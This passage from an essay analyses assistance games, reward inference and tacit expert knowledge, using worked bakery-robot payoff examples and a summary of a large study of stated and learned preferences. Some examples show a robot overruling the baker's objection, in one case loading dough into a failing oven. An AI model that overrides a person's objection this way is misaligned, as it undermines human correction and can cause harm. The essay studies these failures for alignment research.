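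The two approaches can be combined. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each possible goal by the machine's current belief that the person holds it. If the weights are equal, the machine just empowers her, and as they concentrate on one goal, it becomes an ordinary assistant. In the bakery, a robot built this way would favour light loaves, but it would also put some value on leaving her time to turn the heat back up.

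## Does a hidden variable capture skill or assume it away?

Nearly every model so far represents what the person knows as something the machine can't see, such as a reward parameter, the feel of the dough or a house plan. A defender of these models could argue that they already cover skill, even skill the person can't explain. A modeller can write anything she privately knows, whether a taste, a fact or a cue she picks up by touch, as a hidden variable that only she observes. And however she acts on that knowledge, some reward function makes her way of acting the best available.

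The argument has one stated premise about hidden variables and another about rewards. It also depends on an unstated premise, that the machine starts with a list of the hidden variable's possible values.

### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists once had trouble with games in which the players don't know each other's payoffs, because each player has to guess what the other wants, what the other guesses about her, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this regress with a hidden variable for each player, called her "type". Before play begins, chance draws the types from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only her own. A type can include anything she privately knows, such as her tastes, resources and beliefs about the others.

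Harsanyi distinguishes three basic things a player may not know: what physical result a set of strategies will produce, how much someone values that result, and which strategies someone has available. A bakery robot may not know whether the dough will rise, whether the baker wants the loaf, or whether she can do a certain kind of fold. He reduces all three to uncertainty about payoffs. If she can't do the fold, the game can treat it as a strategy with a payoff so low that she would never choose it.

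A modeller can often represent the same gap in knowledge in more than one way. In Harsanyi's example, one army doesn't know how many guns the other has. The modeller could treat this as uncertainty about what will happen if the enemy fires half its guns, or about whether the enemy is able to fire a thousand.

In an assistance game, θ is the human's type. Garber and colleagues also put θ into the state, along with everything else the human observes.

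### One payoff table, two bakeries

The payoffs from the first bakery example are enough to show what this achieves.

| | Good case (probability ½) | Bad case (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot loads the dough | +4 | −6 |
| Robot holds back | 0 | 0 |

In one bakery, the good case is that the dough is ready. In another, the dough is always ready, and the good case is that the baker wants this loaf today. In both, the baker knows which case it is and the robot doesn't, so deferring to her is worth 2 and the optimal policies are identical. More generally, Battigalli (2023) writes in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that one mathematical structure can represent both ignorance of the game itself and ignorance of a chance event, although the two interpretations differ in important ways.

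The two bakeries start to differ once the robot gets a second opinion. Suppose this opinion is right 95% of the time, the baker is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the second opinion favours loading and the baker objects, the probability of the good case is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68. Loading is then worth about 0.8, so the robot overrules her.

If the robot's opinion comes from a probe in the dough, overruling her is sensible, and anyone can settle the dispute by cutting the loaf open. If it comes from a program that predicts her wishes from past orders, the robot is baking her a loaf she has just refused. She may have misspoken, but the program's 95% accuracy could only be established by comparing its predictions with what she said or did on other occasions. The program therefore can't replace her as the judge of her wishes the way a probe can replace her as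 a judge of dough.

A better oven would also affect the bakeries differently. Suppose it turns unready dough into passable bread, worth +1. If the hidden variable is whether the dough is ready, the robot should now load every tray, and asking gains nothing. If the hidden variable is what the baker wants, an unwanted loaf is still worth −6, and asking still gains 2. A robot that had only the payoff table, and didn't know what the two cases stood for, couldn't tell whether the new oven mattered.

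The two kinds of knowledge also go out of date differently. Dough keeps rising, so what the baker felt at six o'clock may be wrong by seven. Her liking for dark loaves may last for years, then change because she has tasted something new. A modeller can let a hidden variable change over time but has to choose how fast. The standard game fixes θ and lets the state change, so a modeller who puts the feel of the dough into θ assumes that the machine can learn it once and never have to update. The partially observable off-switch game avoids the choice only because it lasts one round.

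Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the paper that introduced assistance games, makes a similar distinction in an interview with Filan (2021). He separates "objective information" about how the world will unfold from "normative information" about how to value the possibilities. He regards an assistance game as a decision problem that explicitly represents a limited channel for normative information.

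Some expert knowledge belongs on neither side of this line. Collins's example was a master baker's sense of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) traces this idea to Wittgenstein, who held that a community's interpretation determines whether someone has followed a rule correctly. On this view, a probe can't measure whether a loaf is acceptable, because that isn't a fact about the dough. It isn't simply what the baker wants either, because she can be wrong about it, for instance after ten years away. A modeller can still write "acceptable here" as a hidden variable that the baker observes with some error. The claim about hidden variables therefore still holds, but only as a claim about what a modeller can write down.

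### A reward for every policy

Any policy is also trivially optimal for some reward, because every policy is optimal when every outcome is worth zero.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a less trivial reward, which gives 1 point whenever the person does what her policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Anyone's behavior is optimal under such a reward. For example, if an apprentice loads every tray at seven o'clock, whether or not it is ready, a reward of 1 for loading at seven makes him a flawless expert because he always earns the point.

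Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about utility functions in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better, or her utility function may assign 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Her behaviour doesn't rule out the second explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention three reasons for preferring a reward to a copy of someone's policy: a machine can use it to outperform her, to act in new environments, or to make its behaviour easier to interpret. The constructed reward can't be used for any of these. A robot that found a way to bake better bread would lose points for departing from the baker's routine. If the bakery switched to spelt flour, the reward would have no entry for spelt until someone found out what she does with it. Anyone who writes this reward down must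 already have her whole policy, so the reward doesn't help explain her skill.

Even a reward that does fit new situations may give the wrong advice there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person walking on a slippery grid. When she tries to step right, she is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. Here are two rewards that no observer could tell apart by watching her:

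| Where she actually moves | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to step right on the slippery grid is worth 1 on average, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, while trying to step left is worth −1 and trying to step up or down is worth 0. If the floor dries and every step goes where she intends, Reward A favours going right and Reward B favours going left. A robot that had inferred Reward B would pull her in the wrong direction.

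Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. For the usual models of behaviour, two rewards that both explain the old behaviour perfectly can be as far apart as possible after even the slightest change in how actions affect the world. The same is true if the discount factor changes.

These are worst cases. Reward B is odd, and a program designed to assume that people have simple rewards might well reject it. Watching someone in several environments also reduces this kind of ambiguity. But if the reason for representing skill as a reward is that the reward carries over to new situations, a guarantee that a reward exists does very little to support that approach.

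### Telling goals from mistakes

More observation doesn't help with a second kind of ambiguity. People make mistakes, so a machine that infers what someone wants must also have a view about how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour her planner. Several pairs of reward and planner explain everything a baker does:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful robot would do |
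|---|---|---|
| Good bread | Well, with some lapses | Help her bake |
| Spoiled bread | Badly, with some lucky exceptions | Spoil the dough |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine | Anything |
| To perform exactly these actions | Perfectly | Help her repeat them |

For any behaviour and any reward, there is provably some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof assumes that the machine can already predict everything a person would do in every situation, so observing her further could not show which reward and planner are hers.

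The simplest explanation may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to generate the baker's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two explanations in the table come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the behaviour itself. The explanation that the baker wants spoiled bread is also about as simple as the explanation that she wants good bread, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of her reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

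They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include all the details of human error. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to specify by how much. This part is a conjecture, but the rest of their argument is enough to show that simplicity alone won't identify what someone wants.

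This difficulty arises in practice with skilled work. Suppose the baker never puts a loaf in the back left corner of the oven. She may know that bread burns there, or she may have picked up the habit in another bakery. A robot could try a loaf there and see it burn, but to conclude that she was right to avoid the corner, the robot has to assume that she doesn't want burnt bread.

People make such judgements about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals and errors are likely, and that nobody could have derived these beliefs from behaviour alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Assistance games include one, that the human acts optimally for θ or chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and it rules out the baker who gets everything backwards.

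How much harm a wrong assumption does depends partly on how skilled the person is. Skalse and Abate show that inference that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error in that assumption. By contrast, a machine that assumes Boltzmann choice will still find the best policy if the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. That condition fits an expert quite well but a beginner badly. The machine also needs a correct model of how actions affect the world, and only the best policy it infers is reliable. If it can't carry out that policy and has to rank the alternatives, its ranking is reliable only if the Boltzmann assumption is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

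Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and attention. They think this assumption may escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it means looking for explanations under which a person's behaviour makes sense. It also suits skilled action, since habit saves an expert the effort of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea, that apparent irrationality was once rational in the environments where humans evolved. They doubted that anyone could apply it in practice, and they objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. With either idea, much of what the argument attributes to the existence of a reward depends on the assumption about how people choose.

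### Who writes the list

Harsanyi's lottery requires every player to know a list of possible types and their probabilities, and assistance games inherit this requirement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses a fixed set of N preferences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that both players know the starting probabilities, so the human can work out what the machine currently believes and choose her actions accordingly. A real baker would need to know what the robot has failed to consider. If she isn't aware that she relies on the smell of the dough, she is unlikely to realise that the robot's list leaves it out.

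This is the weakest part of the argument, because it may not occur to any designer to list tacit knowledge. Filan says in the interview that a learner can recover from starting probabilities that are off by a factor of two, but not from a list of possibilities that omits the true one. Hadfield-Menell agrees that missing features cause many failures. His example is Facebook, whose systems can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret it. He also considers the choice of starting probabilities a gap in current work on assistance games.

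Suppose the bakery robot's list has two entries, ready and unready, and a probe has made it 99% sure that the dough is ready. The baker, who still answers wrongly one time in ten, tells it to stop because she hears a sound that means the oven's fan is failing. The robot can interpret her objection only as a claim that the dough is unready. It lowers its probability that the dough is ready to about 0.92 and estimates that loading is worth about 3.2, so it loads the dough into the faulty oven.

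A designer could add a third entry, "something is wrong that isn't on this list", and set the value of loading to −6 in that case too. If the robot gives this entry a probability of more than about 6% before the baker speaks, it will obey her. This seems sensible, and nobody has to put the sound of the fan into words. But the designer has to choose the probability without any record of the problems it covers. The entry also gives the robot nothing to listen for, so it helps only while the baker is in the room.

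Researchers debate whether ordinary models can represent this kind of ignorance at all. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reviews a theorem that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 about standard models, in which an agent has a set of possible states and knows whatever holds in all the states it can't rule out. Under some plausible conditions on unawareness, an agent that always knows the truths common to every state is never unaware of anything. It can be unsure whether the fan is failing, but it can't have failed to think of the fan. Under the same conditions, an agent that knows everything its knowledge implies can be unaware of something only if it knows nothing at all.

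*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) replies that the theorem is not general enough to rule these models out. It gives a new impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is also aware of A and of B, and suggests that two important notions of awareness don't meet this condition. Ordinary models may therefore be able to represent unawareness. This would help a theorist describe what the robot is unaware of, but not a designer who is unaware of the same things.

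Coding agents already fail in this way. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes one that broke an agreement between parts of a program. The agreement appeared nowhere in the task or in the code the agent used. Nothing the agent could see suggested that anything was missing, so it had no reason to ask, and it confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. It introduces open-universe assistance games, in which the machine writes possible goals in ordinary language and revises both the goals and their probabilities during a conversation. In three text-based domains, the machine's behaviour fit people's preferences better with this method than when it relied on the conversation alone. The method helps someone whose goal is unusual but easy to state, but it does much less for the baker,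 who can't put what she notices into words.

### Knowledge that exists only in the playing

One could object that a hidden variable is the wrong kind of thing to represent skill, because it has a value before anyone acts, whereas a skilled person often knows what to do only once she is doing it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper about computer memory, distinguishes knowledge that is unstated only because nobody has asked the right question from knowledge that exists only while a process runs in a certain way. Polanyi's pianist is a human example of the second kind, since he stops playing well if he starts watching his fingers to find out how he does it.

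Assistance games can accommodate more of this than the objection suggests. In the game that Emmons and colleagues study, the human's observations depend on her actions, and her policy can depend on everything she has done and observed so far. Pressing the dough is an action, the way it springs back is an observation, and she can decide where to press next based on both. She doesn't need to have the answer in mind beforehand. A modeller could even represent the pianist by adding an action, "attend to your fingers", that makes him play badly.

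This reply accounts for the information that acting produces, but not for the skill of acting well. Skill is a mapping from situations to good actions. In a game, this mapping is a policy, and an optimal policy pair already includes it. A novice and a master who press the same dough feel the same springback, so in the game they have the same observation and the same optimal response. The difference between them disappears because the model assumes that everyone makes the best use of what they feel.

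A modeller could add the player's skill to the hidden variable, since Harsanyi's types can include psychological attributes. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they gave each simulated drone pilot a single number for skill. But such a number measures only how good someone is, not what she is good at. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their human model on recordings of people building, so its skill came from data and not from the hidden variable.

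### What the model is for

Much of this criticism would matter less if nobody took the human in an assistance game to be a realistic model of a person. Hadfield-Menell tells Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that his original version was meant as the simplest case. He doesn't think building current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because those systems can't yet keep track of the necessary kinds of uncertainty. The games can, however, identify problems that no amount of good communication would solve. If the machine is still unsure about something important even when both players use the best possible policies, people need to give it more information before they rely on it.

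He also acknowledges a difficulty with θ. If it stands for what would be good for someone overall, it may well be fixed, but she can hardly be said to observe it, and it may be related to her behaviour in a very complicated way. If it stands for what she feels like today, she probably observes it, but it won't stay fixed. The standard game requires θ to be both fixed and observed. The assistive bandit, which he helped to develop, doesn't require her to observe it from the start.

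Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a reward function is often the wrong way to represent what people value. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't represent the importance of keeping a promise unless the modeller has included the promise in the state. A single number also can't represent values that a person doesn't trade off against each other. Suppose a baker thinks neither a rustic loaf nor a sandwich loaf is better. If she valued them equally, she would prefer a slightly improved sandwich loaf to the rustic one. If she still can't choose between those two, no single number for each loaf fits her judgements.

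They also argue that people work out their preferences from more basic reasons, using concepts such as helpfulness or beauty that both describe and evaluate. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, someone has to compare it with existing knowledge in the field. A machine that learned only which papers a reader preferred would have little basis for judging an unfamiliar one. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. This seems closer to how an experienced baker would judge a strange loaf, though they report no tests of the model.

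They still think learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Deciding whether to load a tray of dough is probably such a task, and +4 and −6 distort it little. People probably wouldn't be willing to weigh everything on one scale when deciding what kind of bakery to run.

A modeller can therefore give a private taste, fact or cue to the human alone, as defenders of hidden variables say, once somebody has thought of it. Finding a reward that fits the human's behaviour adds almost nothing to their case, because one can be constructed in the same way for the apprentice who loads every tray at seven. And since nobody can be sure that the modeller has included every relevant taste, fact and cue, a machine has reason to take a skilled person's objection seriously even when it can't identify anything she might have noticed.

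## Asking, learning or handing over the decision

A robot can use a baker's knowledge in three ways. It can ask her to describe the dough and then decide for itself, learn to judge dough from examples, or leave the decision to her. Learning from examples may still work if she can't describe what she feels, because a person doesn't always have to be able to state their knowledge for a machine to learn it.

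### Stating and learning

Whether a baker can state something and whether a machine can learn it are separate questions, as the slow flour and the cancelled order showed, so there are four possible cases:

| | A machine could learn it from examples | A machine could not |
|---|---|---|
| She can state it | How long a large loaf takes to bake | The electricity will go off at noon today |
| She can't state it | Which crusts look right | How this morning's dough feels, if the robot has only a camera |

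A sensor that could feel the dough would move this example out of the last cell, even if the baker could describe the dough no better than before. What she can state also depends on who is listening, since another baker may understand "a bit sleepy" when the robot doesn't.

The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that the makers of a home bread machine had made a master baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro made bread with and without a machine to test this claim (*The bread-making machine*, 2007). A good loaf from the machine would not be enough to prove the claim, because the makers could have found working settings by trial and error, without anyone putting the baker's knowledge into words, or the machine's owner could be supplying some of the judgement.

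### The same tray under each option

A small game makes it possible to compare the options. The baker can feel whether the dough is slack (soft and inclined to spread), ready or tight (stiff and inclined to burst). Only the robot knows whether the oven is cool or hot. All six combinations are equally likely, and holding the dough back is worth 0. Loading it is worth:

| | Slack | Ready | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
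| Cool oven | −6 | +4 | +2 |
| Hot oven | +2 | +4 | −6 |

If the robot decides alone, loading is worth (−6 + 4 + 2)/3 = 0 on average whether the oven is cool or hot, so the robot's expected reward is 0 whatever it does.

If it always defers, the baker must decide without knowing the temperature. Loading is worth (−6 + 2)/2 = −2 on average when the dough is slack, 4 when it is ready and (2 − 6)/2 = −2 when it is tight. She allows loading only when the dough is ready, which is the case for a third of the trays, so the pair earns an average of 4/3 per tray.

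Suppose instead that she only reports "tight" or "not tight", and the robot decides. If the dough is tight, the robot loads it in a cool oven, which is worth 2, and holds it back in a hot one. Dough that is not tight may be slack or ready. The values of loading in those two cases add up to −6 + 4 = −2 in a cool oven, so the robot holds back, and to 2 + 4 = 6 in a hot one, so it loads. The total over the six cases is 2 + 6 = 8, and the average is 8/6 = 4/3, the same as for always deferring.

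Choosing different words doesn't help. If she says "ready" or "not ready", the robot loads ready dough in either oven and holds back everything else. This earns 4 + 4 = 8 in total, which again averages 4/3. Reporting "slack" or "not slack" is the mirror image of the report about tightness.

With three words, she can tell the robot exactly which dough it is. The robot then loads in the four cases where loading is the better choice, for a total of 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12, or an average of 2 over all six cases. That is the highest average possible, even for someone who knew both the dough and the oven.

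Two words are enough to earn the same 2 if the robot also leaves some decisions to her. She again says "tight" or "not tight". When the oven is hot, the robot decides, holding back tight dough and loading the rest, for 2 + 4 = 6. When the oven is cool, it waits for her. She knows that it waits only when the oven is cool, so she allows ready and tight dough and stops slack dough, for 4 + 2 = 6. The total is 12 again. She learns the temperature from the robot's waiting, which is an example of the implicit communication that Garber and colleagues describe.

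Without the report, waiting only when the oven is cool would be a poor plan. The robot would earn nothing when the oven is hot, so its average would be 6/6 = 1, less than it would get by always deferring.

The plan also needs a baker who thinks about why the robot is asking. A baker who doesn't would stop tight dough in the cool oven, and the average would fall to 10/6 = 5/3. The robot can avoid this loss by loading the dough itself when the oven is cool and she has said "tight", and asking her only when she has said "not tight". The dough is then slack or ready, and she answers correctly in both cases without thinking about the oven.

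The robot could also tell her whether the oven is cool or hot and leave every decision to her. This too earns 2, by the theorem on full reporting.

### A probe that learns

Now suppose that the baker has no words for dough at all, but the bakery has trained a probe on trays she sorted by touch. The probe reads the dough correctly with probability p, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers. In a cool oven, the robot loads whenever the probe reads "ready" or "tight". It therefore loads slack dough with probability 1 − p, and ready or tight dough with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. The average payoff is

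⅓ × [−6(1 − p) + 4(1 + p)/2 + 2(1 + p)/2] = ⅓ × (9p − 3) = 3p − 1.

The hot oven gives the same result with slack and tight swapped. A probe earns 3p − 1, which is 0 if it guesses at random (p = 1/3) and 2 if it is perfect. It does better than always deferring, which earns 4/3, when p is more than 7/9, or about 78%.

| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The robot decides alone | 0 |
| The baker always decides | 4/3 |
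| She gives a two-word report and the robot decides | 4/3 |
| She gives a two-word report and decides when the oven is cool | 2 |
| She gives a three-word report and the robot decides | 2 |
| The robot relies on the probe | 3p − 1 |

The robot should defer to the baker when p is 0.7 and rely on the probe when p is 0.9, although her ability to explain what she knows is the same in both cases. To find out which case applies, the bakery has to compare the probe's readings with her judgements by touch on fresh trays, so it needs her judgement to decide whether the probe can replace it.

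Asking her is still useful when the robot has a good probe. If the robot asks her when the oven is cool and uses the probe when it is hot, it earns 2 half the time and 3p − 1 the other half, for an average of (3p + 1)/2. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, that is 1.85, compared with 1.7 for the probe alone. For any p between 5/9 and 1, this policy beats both always using the probe and always deferring.

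### Judgements on 2.8 million texts

In October 2026, Alexander Spangher and colleagues published *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a large study of how much a machine can learn beyond what people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. People had made these judgements in the ordinary course of events, for instance by accepting a conference paper, putting an article on a homepage or upvoting a joke. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest come from totals, such as the number of likes.

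The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from this material. In each, a predictor has to distinguish the texts people preferred from the others. They compared three kinds of predictor:

- programs that check a text mechanically, for example by running a software change against its tests
- the same programs combined with written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, which a language model scores one at a time
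- a language model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts, with or without the criteria scores

Many of the programs are crude. One meant to check a story's plot measured the story's length, its paragraphing and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" became more frequent after the opening.

A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that wasn't preferred, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the programs scored 0.609, the programs with 144 written criteria scored 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and written criteria together therefore achieved 57% of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292). The paper calls the other 43% the articulability gap. The programs alone achieved 37%, and the 20 points that the written criteria add are the verifiability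 gap.

### The gaps by field

Results for all the predictors needed to calculate these gaps are available for 28 of the tasks. Calculating the share for each task and taking the median in each field gives the following:

| Field | Tasks | Median share captured by programs and written criteria | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
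| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academic research | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper's introduction groups humour with fiction and peer review as fields where only 61–85% of preference can be put into words, but the paper also calls humour "highly articulable". Both descriptions fit the figures, because humour is at the top of that group and much closer to law than to fiction. Humour stands out for how little of it a program can check. In the median humour task, the programs captured only 30%. For example, the language model could judge whether a joke misdirects the reader and then reveals the trick, but a program that counts words and punctuation is very unlikely to be able to.

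The low figure of 27% in fiction comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities. When the researchers fitted the criteria to each community separately, the score rose from 0.606 to between 0.696 and 0.837. Each community's standards were fairly easy to state, and much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered.

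Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers connect this with Collins's idea of tacit knowledge that belongs to a society. But the tasks with the most judges are mostly popular votes, and those with the fewest are often choices by one editor or one person who asked a question, so the correlation may reflect the kind of decision rather than the number of people.

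### Whether better rubrics would close the gap

To test whether a gap could be due simply to a lack of good criteria, the researchers added criteria until new ones stopped helping. On the Reddit stories, increasing the criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that it would level off at 0.668. They also estimate that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031 on any task.

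The trained model might also have an unfair advantage, since it can use features that predict votes but are unrelated to quality, such as a story's length or genre. Correcting for such features lowered its score on the stories from 0.79 to about 0.73, which is still above 0.668 but removes roughly half of the original gap.

Other methods of finding criteria also reduce the gaps. On 13 tasks, the researchers added criteria from several of these methods and allowed for criteria nobody had found yet. The average gap fell from 38% to 21% of what the trained model could predict, and on two tasks it nearly disappeared. Current rubrics therefore seem to leave out more than they have to, though on most tasks the criteria still missed something the trained model had learned.

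An experiment on citations gives some idea of what it learns. The researchers gave the criteria-based predictor a memory that showed how often similar earlier papers had been cited. This closed 46% of the gap without any new criteria, and the memory alone predicted citations better than all the criteria together. Whether a paper will be influential depends on what else the field has published. Someone who has read the field knows that other work, but a rubric applied to one abstract doesn't include it. The same kind of memory didn't help predict which jokes people would upvote.

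Two people also read texts that the trained model did well on and the criteria-based model did badly on. They often noticed clear writing, a twist at the end or a novel idea, but found these properties hard to describe further. One example is the BBC headline "Aphantasia: A life without mental images", for an article that became one of the most read on the site. The trained model gave it a 62% chance of doing so, and the criteria-based model gave it 10%.

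### Choosing by the stated criteria

A machine that chooses by the criteria people have stated can miss what they haven't stated. In a study of 992 questions from a mathematics website, whose askers had each accepted one of several answers, a criteria-based predictor picked the accepted answer 50% of the time and a trained model 57%. Only the trained model was right in 218 cases, and only the criteria-based predictor was right in 152. Across 16 sets of human choices, the trained model did better in 13, tied in two and did worse in one.

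The researchers also expected that a system rewarded for meeting stated criteria would drift away from unstated preferences. To examine this, they had both predictors rank pools of mostly machine-written texts. If choosing by the criteria loses more than choosing by the trained model, the criteria's top-ranked text should place lower in the trained model's ranking than the trained model's top-ranked text places in the criteria's ranking. The main text reports such a difference, with the criteria's top-ranked text at about the 60th percentile and the trained model's at about the 70th. The appendix's detailed results put them at the 69th and 71st, and the order is reversed for mathematics answers.

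That is weak evidence for drift. In the larger of two story experiments, the criteria-based predictor chose a human-written story in 74% of the pools, compared with 55% for the trained model. One would not expect this if stated criteria favoured bland machine prose. The researchers have not yet trained a system to write to the criteria, which would be the direct test. People's actual choices are better evidence that a rubric misses part of what they prefer.

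### What the trained model has learned

Spangher and colleagues write that the gap they measured is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it". They ruled out several other explanations but had no direct way to identify tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor might be able to state things that the automatic methods missed. A language model that reads thousands of jokes can also propose criteria that no one who upvoted them could have stated.

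The gap still matters to the choice between asking and learning, because it consists of preferences that the written criteria missed and the trained model predicted. People's failure to state a preference therefore doesn't by itself mean that they have to make the decision. The same would be true in the bakery if the baker couldn't describe the dough but a probe had learned to assess it fairly well.

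*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends prompts and rubrics where the gap is small and more caution where it is large. For tasks whose tacit knowledge no learning method can recover, it tentatively recommends leaving the judgement to people. This is sensible, but the size of the gap can't identify those tasks. A large gap means a machine has already learned a lot that the rubric leaves out, which is a reason to train machines on judgements instead of rubrics. Knowledge that is neither stated nor learned would show up only in the trained model's errors, which also reflect chance and personal taste.

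Those errors can be large. In predicting whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, the trained model scored 0.777, while the average recommendation from half of the paper's reviewers scored 0.881. The comparison somewhat favors the reviewers, because their recommendations influence the decision. Still, people who had read the paper evidently knew a good deal about its chances that the model's predictions didn't reflect.

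In one small task, the relevant knowledge wasn't in the text at all. The researchers tried to predict which sketches the television show *Saturday Night Live* would cut after its dress rehearsal. Given 36 scripts that aired and 36 that didn't, programs and written criteria did no better than guessing, though with so few scripts, a modest ability to predict could have gone unnoticed. The producers had watched the performances and heard the audience, which gave them information that no rubric could recover from the scripts.

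The paper also mentions tasks in which a group keeps changing what counts as good. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch give the example of writing a genuine love letter, which can't be done the same way every time. A model trained on letters that people once found moving might predict last year's taste well but become less accurate as taste changes. A machine that had learned to judge in such a field would therefore have to keep consulting people who are still part of the group.

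Nearly all of the study's judgements are about finished texts. An editor choosing a story has the whole text, and so does the model, but a baker has to gather information by handling the dough and act on it before the dough changes. The study's results are therefore a better guide to whether a machine could learn to sort her finished loaves than to whether it could take over while the dough is rising. A comparable test of her touch would need a record of what her fingers felt before each decision.
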